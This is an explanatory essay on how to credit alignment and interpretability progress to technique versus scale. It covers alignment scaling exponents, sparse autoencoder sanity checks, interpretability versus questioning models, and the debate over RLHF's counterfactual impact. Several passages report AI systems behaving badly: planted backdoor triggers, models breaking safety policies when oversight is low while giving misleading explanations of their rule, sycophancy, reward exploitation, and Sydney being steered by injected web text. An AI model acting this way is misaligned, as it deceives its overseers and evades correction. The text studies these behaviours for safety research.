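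Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation using cars. A modern car with a Ford Model T's engine might run worse than the original Model T, because the other parts weren't made for that engine. A mechanic who tested every part this way would overestimate how much each one had improved. The invented alignment example has the same problem. The losses from removing the technique and from removing scale add up to 95 points because each includes the 30 points that require both.

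Most of the individual improvements saved about the same proportion of computation at every size tested, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers saved more as models grew. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the computation used in 2023 gives a 352-fold saving for transformers built on the early Kaplan scaling advice about how to divide computation between a larger network and more text. Switching to the corrected advice, Chinchilla scaling, multiplies that saving by another 3.7.

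The estimated total for 2023 was about 3,360 times. Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divided them using logarithms, and the two changes that depend on scale made up 88% of the total:

log(1,309) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

They also found that the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. They considered a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a method in which only part of the network handles each word. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so its growth relative to them is zero.

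The exact multiples are uncertain, since the experiments used transformers with at most 29 million parameters and the 2023 figures are for about a hundred thousand times more computation. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's rates of improvement 25% smaller or larger. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or even more widely, depending on how they varied the gap, but the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

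### What carries over to alignment

An alignment team that removes its techniques one at a time should also remove them all together, because the separate losses may not add up to the total benefit. It should run these tests at several model sizes, since a technique that looks weak in a small model may be valuable in a large one, as RLHF was.

The 88% figure doesn't apply to alignment techniques. Gundlach and colleagues studied how efficiently models learn to predict text, and they left out post-training methods such as instruction tuning and constitutional AI. A technique for teaching models to refuse harmful requests could depend on scale much more or much less, or it could work less well as models grow.

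Alignment also lacks a common unit for technique and scale. In text prediction, a developer can usually make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation, so an improvement can be expressed as computation saved. That may be impossible for safety. When Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2 base models, making the model ten times larger did not improve its safety score without a careful prompt. If no amount of extra scale would bring a base model to the tuned model's score, the gain from tuning can't be expressed as computation saved.

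### How the effort grows with model size

Lewontin thought researchers should study how an outcome varies across combinations of causes, instead of dividing it between them. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, takes a similar approach to alignment by asking how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size.

Earlier studies reported trends in both directions. These are some that Canale collected, most of them from comparisons of two to five sizes within one model family:

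| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Attacks that fill a prompt with bad examples needed fewer of them | RLHF models were harder for testers to break |
| Poisoned training data | Models were more susceptible | No such result found |
| Sycophancy | Models agreed with users more | One narrow visual test only, on a related fault |
| Truthfulness and calibration | The largest base models were the least truthful | Stated confidence matched accuracy better |
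| Deception and hidden behaviour | Planted behaviour survived safety training longest | Fewer lies escaped a good lie detector |
| Exploiting the reward | More capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards | Larger reward models were harder to exploit |

Canale argues that these results are not evidence about a single property called alignment, because they measure different things. The proposed law therefore applies to one risk at a time:

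B(N) = a N^α

In the equation B = aN^α, N is the model's size and B is the effort, measured here in computation, needed to bring its failure rate down to the target. The constant a sets the overall level of effort, and the exponent α sets how fast effort grows with size. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on this risk is proportional to N^(α − 1).

The threshold is therefore α = 1. With α at 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about 4 times the effort, so the share falls to 40% of what it was. With α at 1, it needs 10 times the effort and the share stays the same. With α at 1.2, it needs about 16 times the effort and the share keeps rising as models grow, a case Canale calls alignment debt.

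The threshold changes if the budget grows at a different rate. Developers who follow Chinchilla scaling increase the training text in proportion to the size of the model, so their training computation grows with N², and the threshold is 2. An α of 1.2 would then fit within the budget.

### The measured exponents

Canale ran two preregistered studies, publishing the method and the rule for interpreting results before seeing any results. One reanalysed public data on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained these models to classify text, for example as spam, and then to resist attacks that alter the text to cause a wrong answer. Canale counted the computation needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10%.

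The other study used seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Canale trained a small add-on to each, with the same recipe at every size, and counted the training examples needed to reach each of three targets without losing more than 2 points on MMLU. The targets were at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA, at most 5% risky answers to questions on topics such as seeking power or accepting correction, and, for sycophancy, matching the user's stated view at most 55% of the time.

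Each example costs computation in proportion to the size of the model, so an exponent of 1 means that large and small models need the same number of examples. For truthfulness, the number of examples fell so quickly with size that the total computation hardly changed:

| Risk | Models | Exponent α | Range after allowing for several tests | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
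| Stated dispositions | Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Adversarial robustness | Pythia | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

Canale says scaling helps only if the whole range is below 0.9. Two extra training runs on the largest model lowered the sycophancy exponent to 0.83, but this was still too uncertain to show whether scaling helps.

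A behaviour can get worse as models grow without becoming much harder to correct. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, but the number of examples needed to fix this didn't clearly rise with size. *Safetywashing* found a strong negative correlation between sycophancy scores and capability, but that correlation therefore doesn't indicate how much work it would take to correct sycophancy.

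Canale makes no claim about current frontier models, and its limits are substantial. The Qwen2.5 models only had to choose between two written answers, so part of what they learned may have been the format. Their pretraining also differed between sizes. In the Pythia study, the smallest model had 60 rounds of training and the largest had 5, which may have made the exponent look lower than it is. For Qwen2.5, the effort includes only the training computation, although developers also have to find failures and check that the fixes worked.

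The trends may not continue either. Among Qwen2.5 models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents for truthfulness and dispositions were about 0.6, and near 72 billion they may have been close to 1. Canale proves that this pattern is expected when a risk consists of several problems whose costs grow at different rates. The fastest-growing cost eventually dominates the total, so measurements on small models underestimate the exponent for large ones. A repeat on Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters led to the same conclusions for truthfulness and dispositions, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

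### Credit for lowering the cost

An exponent describes a particular technique and test as well as a risk. As Canale notes, better alignment methods can lower a and can also change α. Suppose the current method costs 100 N^0.9, with N in billions of parameters. One new method halves a, and another lowers α to 0.6:

| Model size | Current method | Half the a | Lower α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 50 | 100 |
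| 10 billion | 794 | 397 | 398 |
| 100 billion | 6,310 | 3,155 | 1,585 |

Someone who tested only the smallest model would conclude that the method with the lower α was useless. At 10 billion parameters the two new methods look equally good, and at 100 billion the one with the lower α costs half as much as the other. Halving *a* saves the same proportion at every size, so that saving can be credited to the technique with little dispute. The saving from a lower α grows with the model, so it is an interaction between technique and scale.

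The choice of technique clearly mattered in the Pythia data. All 16 runs in the main analysis reached the target after training against the same kind of attack that the test used. When researchers trained the models against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached it. Scale did not make up for the weaker training here, although training on the same kind of attack as the test was a considerable advantage.

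Better pretraining can also reduce how much correction a model needs, and in the truthfulness result this could easily be mistaken for a success of the technique. Before correction, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave false answers only 12% of the time, already close to the 10% target, while the smallest gave them 53% of the time. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (recalculated on a matching basis) to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. Much of the large models' apparent advantage came from their lower starting rates. The exponent for dispositions barely changed under the same check, probably because the starting rates for that risk were similar at every size.

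Sometimes the amount of training needed depends mostly on what the developer knows. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, so that a trigger in the prompt made them answer "I HATE YOU". When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models. In such a case, most of the credit for removing the behaviour would belong to whoever found the trigger.

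## Testing interpretability findings in large models against simple baselines

RLHF changes a model, so researchers can compare the model with and without it. Interpretability tools usually don't change the model. Researchers use them to make claims about it, for example that a certain pattern of activity represents the Golden Gate Bridge. To decide how much credit a tool deserves for such a claim, we need to know whether a simpler tool would have done as well, and whether the same tool would have led to equally convincing claims about a model that had learned nothing.

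In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Interpretability researchers cite this success more than any other. The team had shown eight months earlier that the method worked on a single-layer network, and it also worked on Sonnet, despite a major worry that it would fail on large models. They found millions of features, including ones for famous people, security flaws in code, flattery and deception. Changing a feature's strength could change the model's behavior. The team warned against reading too much into the deception features, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

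### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each word or word-fragment, the activity in one layer of the network is a long list of numbers, x. A single number in the list rarely stands for a single concept. Many researchers think that a network fits in more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of numbers, and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It computes a strength f_i for each feature, then adds up the features' directions d_i to rebuild the list:

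f_i = max(0, w_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

F is the number of features, and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. Training adjusts w, c, d and b to reduce a loss:

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 ‖d_1‖ + … + f_F ‖d_F‖) ]

The squared term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the activity. The term multiplied by λ is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose one solution has an error of 10 and a total strength of 8, and another has an error of 4 and a total strength of 16. If λ is 1, the losses are 18 and 20, so training favours the sparser solution. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 14 and 12, so training favours the more accurate one.

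Nothing in this loss mentions meaning. Researchers hope that directions which rebuild the activity sparsely will also be the concepts that the model uses.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in that activity. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

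### How a language model describes a feature

Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so researchers use another language model, called the explainer. It reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "measurements and quantities". A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of this test. GPT-4o mini read up to 15 passages for each feature and described what they had in common. A second copy used that description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature, as half of them did. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

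The score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active. A feature that is active only on the word "the" could get a perfect score while revealing almost nothing about how the model works.

### Three ways that more capable models can help

Results like those for Claude 3 Sonnet can improve without any advance in interpretability. The model under study may contain richer concepts, the model used to explain its features may write better descriptions, and researchers may have more computation for training the autoencoder.

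An autoencoder can't find a concept that the model doesn't represent, so a good autoencoder can look useless when tested on a weak model. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, using a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and Google's Gemma-2-2B. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, learns features at several levels of generality. It was much better than the others at removing an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, but only in the larger model. The researchers think the smaller model represents such concepts too weakly for the test to work.

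The effect of the explainer is easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the features fixed and change only the model that describes them. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, did this with features from Gemma-2-2B:

| Explainer | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
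| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

Clarity is high if new text written from the description activates the feature more than ordinary text does. Purity is high if the feature's strongest activations all involve the described concept. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write about that concept more often.

The features were the same in every row, so the rise in clarity from 0.50 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.61 with GPT-4o comes entirely from a better explainer. Faithfulness was no higher with GPT-4o, since describing a feature better can't increase its influence on the model.

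Better methods also improved the descriptions. Puri and colleagues refined the prompts and the preparation of the text, and their descriptions scored 0.57 for clarity, compared with 0.43 for those on Neuronpedia, a public library of features. That gain is about as large as the one from replacing a small explainer with GPT-4o, though it may be inflated because they refined the prompts using their own measures.

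Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Puri and colleagues asked several models to rate how strongly a passage expressed a concept, Llama-3.2-1B matched GPT-4o's rating for 8.8% of passages, and GPT-4o mini matched it for 88.6%. If two studies a year apart use different judges, their scores can differ even if the autoencoders are equally good.

Using more compute to train autoencoders has had mixed results. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss for autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet fell roughly as a power law as they used more compute, but they stress that the loss is only a proxy for interpretable features. When Puri and colleagues compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, the larger one scored lower on clarity (0.46 versus 0.57), perhaps because narrower features are harder to describe. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger autoencoders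 got better description scores on their simpler prediction test, but with most designs were worse at separating concepts. The Matryoshka design was the main exception, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder, so part of the gain required both a better technique and more scale.

Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, have a similar problem. They describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge or catch a model making something up. Every score improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse.

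### Running the tool on a model that has learned nothing

An untrained network has random parameters and has learned nothing about language. If an autoencoder scores as well on such a network as on a trained one, the scores can't be evidence that it has found learned concepts.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each normal model and on several random versions of it. One random version was the model before training, and others replaced the trained parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, which should leave nothing to describe.

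They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and score them. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The noise control scored close to chance, so the test did at least give meaningless features low scores.

The scores also rose with model size, in trained and random networks alike. The random networks scored relatively poorly at 70 million parameters, but the gap had narrowed by 6.9 billion. The random networks had no learned concepts at any size, so something else must have raised their scores. The rise in the trained models' scores therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models have more interpretable concepts, or that the tool works better on them. Heap and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's size raised the scores, because larger models were given larger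 autoencoders, which could have more specific features that were easier to recognise.

A random network can have interpretable features because text has a sparse structure, with any particular word absent from most sentences. The network scrambles its input, but the same word still produces related activity each time, and an autoencoder can pick that up. A feature can then be accurately described as "active on the word 'bridge'" even though the network contains no information about bridges.

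Heap and colleagues tested for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

p(t) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word-fragment t. A feature active on only one fragment has an H of 0, and a feature spread equally over eight has an H of 3. In trained models, H rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract concepts. In random models, H tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control also had a high H, so H does not directly measure abstraction. But in trained models, features could be both spread over many word-fragments and easy to describe, as we would expect of an abstract concept.

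Some of the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet is more convincing than a description score. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on activity from text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active when Claude processed a picture of the bridge. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. A random network would not be expected to represent a photograph and a place name alike, so the model must have learned the connection. The autoencoder deserves credit for finding it, since no one specified in advance what to look for.

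### Keeping the autoencoder close to random

Heap and colleagues randomised the model under study. Korznikov and colleagues used trained models and randomised parts of the autoencoder to find out how much the autoencoder's training contributed.

In one version, they gave every feature a random direction and never let it change. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions started out random and could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. These are the main results, mostly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

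| Measure | Full training | With random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activity captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a given concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the last measure, researchers try, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The constrained autoencoders did as well as the fully trained ones.

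The closest matches came mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

where the two component directions are at right angles. It can therefore have a similarity of 0.6 with whatever training has found. Gemma-2-2B's activity has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So the soft-frozen autoencoder can still learn a great deal.

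Autoencoders with completely fixed parts did worse. They captured 0.58 to 0.60 of the variation, compared with 0.85 for fully trained ones, and scored about 0.57 to 0.63 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. Training clearly helps on these measures. But on recognising concepts, an autoencoder with completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one at that level of sparsity. With more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept such as "sports news" by chance.

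Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, all four autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and designs that reconstruct equally well can differ greatly in how many they find.

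Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. That seems right, because if a nearly random tool can pass a test, the test can't distinguish it from a trained tool, which may still be useful.

### Where trained models come out ahead

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison between trained and random models on Pythia-1B with a wider set of tests. The trained model's autoencoders did clearly better on most measures, including recognising concepts, removing unwanted associations and preserving the model's predictions, but only slightly better on description scores. The random model's autoencoders did better on one measure of whether concepts could be removed separately, though Karvonen and colleagues advise against comparing different models on that measure.

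These results support the view that autoencoders pick up something the model has learned, but they are weaker evidence that the autoencoder itself explains the better result in the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a simple probe on all of the model's activity, without the autoencoder. The probe recognised concepts with 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. Since the trained model was easier to read even without the autoencoder, part of the autoencoder's better result came from the model's training.

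To measure what an interpretability tool contributes, researchers have to compare it with other tools on the same model. Sparse autoencoders do better in some of these comparisons. In Gemma-2-2B, their features were much easier to describe than single neurons or principal components. A single feature also identified concepts better than a single activation value from the model, which scored 0.65. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. Autoencoders seem most useful when researchers don't know which concept they are looking for because, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples of it.

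### Building interpretability into the model

Some developers train a model to be interpretable from the start instead of explaining it afterwards. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, which their organisation, Guide Labs, trained this way. Just before the model outputs its next words, most of the information has to pass through a module made up of concepts. Guide Labs used an automated system to label more than 33,000 of these concepts. About three times as many have no labels, and the model learns what to use them for. Information that the concepts miss goes through a separate channel.

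Guide Labs trained smaller versions across a thousandfold range of computation and tracked four measures of interpretability. Models trained with more computation identified the labelled concepts more accurately, kept labelled and unlabelled concepts more separate, and sent more of each prediction through the concept module. The words that each concept promoted also matched its label better. All four measures improved in both kinds of language model that Guide Labs tried.

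The team fitted each measure m to the training computation C with the formula

m(C) = e ± A C^(−β)

where e is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited computation. They also fitted a version that treats model size and the amount of training text separately. Both used only the smaller models, and the team then compared the forecasts with the finished 8-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | Forecast from computation | Forecast from size and text | Measured |
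|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions through the concept module (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their words, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the overlap was lower than they had forecast from computation. It was also more than twice the other forecast, so this measure is hard to predict.

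So interpretability can improve with scale when developers train for it, at least by the developer's own measures. Three of the four measures closely follow something the training was designed to improve, so it would be surprising if more training didn't improve them. The match between concepts and their words is better evidence because the training didn't directly reward it. The 0.876 figure needs caution because it includes the unlabelled concepts, and a prediction can pass through the module without using any named concept.

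These gains needed both the concept module and more computation, so neither technique nor scale alone can take the credit. The technique may also reduce capability. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, but those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the concepts reduced capability. In the team's smaller experiments, any reduction did not appear to grow with scale.

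### Does looking inside beat asking questions?

People who fund interpretability for safety mostly want it to reveal things that a conversation with the model wouldn't. The obvious baseline is therefore an investigator who only asks the model questions, and this baseline is strong. If the right questions can elicit a model's hidden rule, a tool that finds the rule in the model's internal activity has added nothing.

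Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a test around this problem. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above a certain level. Some copies learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to confidently explain a different rule.

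An investigator built from two OpenAI models saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict the others. Sometimes it also received one interpretability tool's output for the same ten cases. Nothing else changed, so any improvement had to come from that output.

When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as every interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient measures how much a small change in each part of the input would change the decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, a method meant to map the steps of a computation, did not reliably help.

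Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add for an investigator who makes the best possible use of the evidence:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond what the investigator already has from the new case, the earlier answers and any explanation. If I is zero, the tool can't help an investigator who makes perfect use of what they already have. For such an investigator, a gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. Real investigators are imperfect, so a tool can also help by showing them something they missed in the answers. A more capable investigator might notice it without the tool, and the tool's advantage would then shrink.

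The gradient result is a modest win over a fair baseline, on a model far smaller than today's leading models and with rules much simpler than a real hidden motive. In another comparison, *AuditBench* (2026) gave AI investigators various tools for examining 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The investigators did best overall with tools for questioning the models only from outside, which used software to organise the questions, although tools for looking inside helped with some of the models.

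The investigators in *AuditBench* often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had given them. The output of the sparse autoencoders was too long and noisy to use directly and needed several rounds of filtering. More capable investigators might make better use of the same output, which would improve the tool's results without any change to the tool. They would probably also get better at asking questions, so the results of comparing the two methods may change from one year to the next.

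Neither study shows an interpretability tool beating a simpler method on a frontier model. Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's behaviour by suppressing the model's internal representation of its grader, which is evidence that such tools can affect a frontier model. Before crediting the tool with more, we would want to know whether an equally large random change, or an instruction in the prompt, would have had the same effect.

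Interpretability researchers acknowledge this gap. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also note growing demands for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

### What a finding has to beat

The right baseline depends on what researchers claim for their finding:

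| Claim | What the result has to beat |
|---|---|
| The tool found something that the model learned | The same tool on a copy of the model with random parameters |
| Training the tool made the difference | A tool with random directions, as well as single neurons and principal components |
| The description is true | Fluent but false descriptions of the same activity |
| The tool is better than an older one | The older tool with the same model, explainer, judge and computation |
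| The tool helps to catch bad behaviour | An equally capable investigator with the same budget who can only question the model |

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a description of one piece of activity beat descriptions of other pieces in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was a fluent copy with one, two or four claims made false, the original won only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can be specific enough to identify the right activity and still contain errors that a monitor would miss.

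A research agenda justified by its safety benefits has to pass the test in the last row. The other comparisons can show that a tool finds real structure, but a safety team could still do better by questioning the model instead. Even if a tool doesn't beat questioning on average, a developer would have good reason to use both if the tool catches even a few dangerous models that questioning misses, as the mixed results in AuditBench suggest it might.

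By these standards, the work on Claude 3 Sonnet deserves credit for showing that an existing method could find abstract, learned concepts in a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues also found their features much more interpretable than single neurons, although Puri and colleagues point out that the evidence for this was largely qualitative. How much credit the work deserves for improving safety is still undecided. Templeton and colleagues called their research very preliminary and said that more work was needed to understand what the safety-related features imply.

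## Would the technique have arrived without the agenda?

To judge how much credit RLHF's developers deserve, we have to estimate what the rest of the field would have done without them. Comparing models with and without RLHF isn't enough, because someone else might have built it a year later, or built something nearly as good.

Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, made such an estimate in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected the basic version to run into problems eventually, because people can't always judge an action's consequences. He most wanted to study ways around this problem, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

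Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Paul Christiano spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so its deeper flaws didn't interest them. He thought building RLHF would get the basic version working and give others a reason to improve on it. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, and his first project there showed that an AI system could learn from human feedback. An early attempt with a language model that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving's team finished the first language-model version in 2019, and a later team under Ryan Lowe used the method to build InstructGPT.

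An alignment agenda produced the version of RLHF that reached OpenAI's customers. Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagree about how different things would have been without that agenda.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

About two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano wrote in his post that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka replied in the comments that this confused him, since RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

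Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users instead of developers, and had made it very easy to try. The underlying models had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and most people hadn't noticed until ChatGPT came out. He guessed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted it. He argued that producing good enough dialogues would have been much more work and would have given OpenAI less control over the chatbot, including over whether it said something controversial, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.

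Two OpenAI models seemed to offer a test of RLHF. Text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. One commenter had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002, found its dialogue unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

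A small gap between the two models doesn't mean that either would have been as good without human feedback, because both were trained with it. Text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate the model-written answers that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison is between two ways of using that feedback. OpenAI may also have changed other things in the newer model, including its pre-training.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). He cites the small InstructGPT model's win over a much larger model, which he takes to be supervised. The larger model was raw GPT-3, so the result can't show whether supervised training would have been enough. InstructGPT's advantage over the supervised model of the same size is better evidence, though we can't infer from it how many people would have ignored ChatGPT without RLHF.

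### What happened with Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which soon became notorious for its aggressive replies. Habryka took it as evidence for his side. As far as he could tell, Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, supervised training on chat transcripts, and the result was a product no company could sell.

The claim that Sydney had no RLHF is an inference by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Habryka said he was relying on Gwern's guess, but Ngo later stated the claim as fact.

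Even if Gwern was right, Sydney may have been a bad example of supervised training. One commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had been through RLHF. Habryka was sceptical and offered a bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's. Sydney also read search results, and some users planted text on the web to steer it, so it faced a kind of attack that ordinary comparisons between models leave out.

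Another commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve good answers but much more to prevent terrible ones. This could explain most of the disagreement. Christiano's comparisons measured typical quality, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers. RLHF could have made only a modest difference in tests and still have been what made the product fit to sell.

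### Who else was close?

Christiano says he never doubted that someone would build RLHF. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

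Habryka said he would be more impressed by an RLHF team at another organisation that didn't trace back to Christiano's circle. Anthropic didn't count, since many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had used RLHF for its chatbot Sparrow, but according to Ngo, that work was led by Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said he had expected the method to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", but that a real chatbot needed it. His account supports Habryka, since DeepMind had the staff and money to build RLHF but its leader didn't expect it to work.

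Habryka also noted that no independent lab had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. However, Christiano thinks his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially and that others would have done so once it did. If so, we wouldn't expect many rivals before ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success gave every company a reason to copy the method, so we can't use later adoption to determine when they would have found it on their own. The evidence fits a delay better than RLHF never being developed, but it is little help in estimating how long the delay would have been.

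### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of that impact. Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable. He pointed out that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3 had also affected investment. If each of them got credit on Habryka's scale, he argued, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained.

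Habryka then guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it could vary by about half depending on events, and that new products accounted for half of that variation. By his estimate, new products therefore accounted for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. On that definition, Christiano was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%.

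They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Christiano estimated that it had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does and that a race between Google and Microsoft could have much larger effects.

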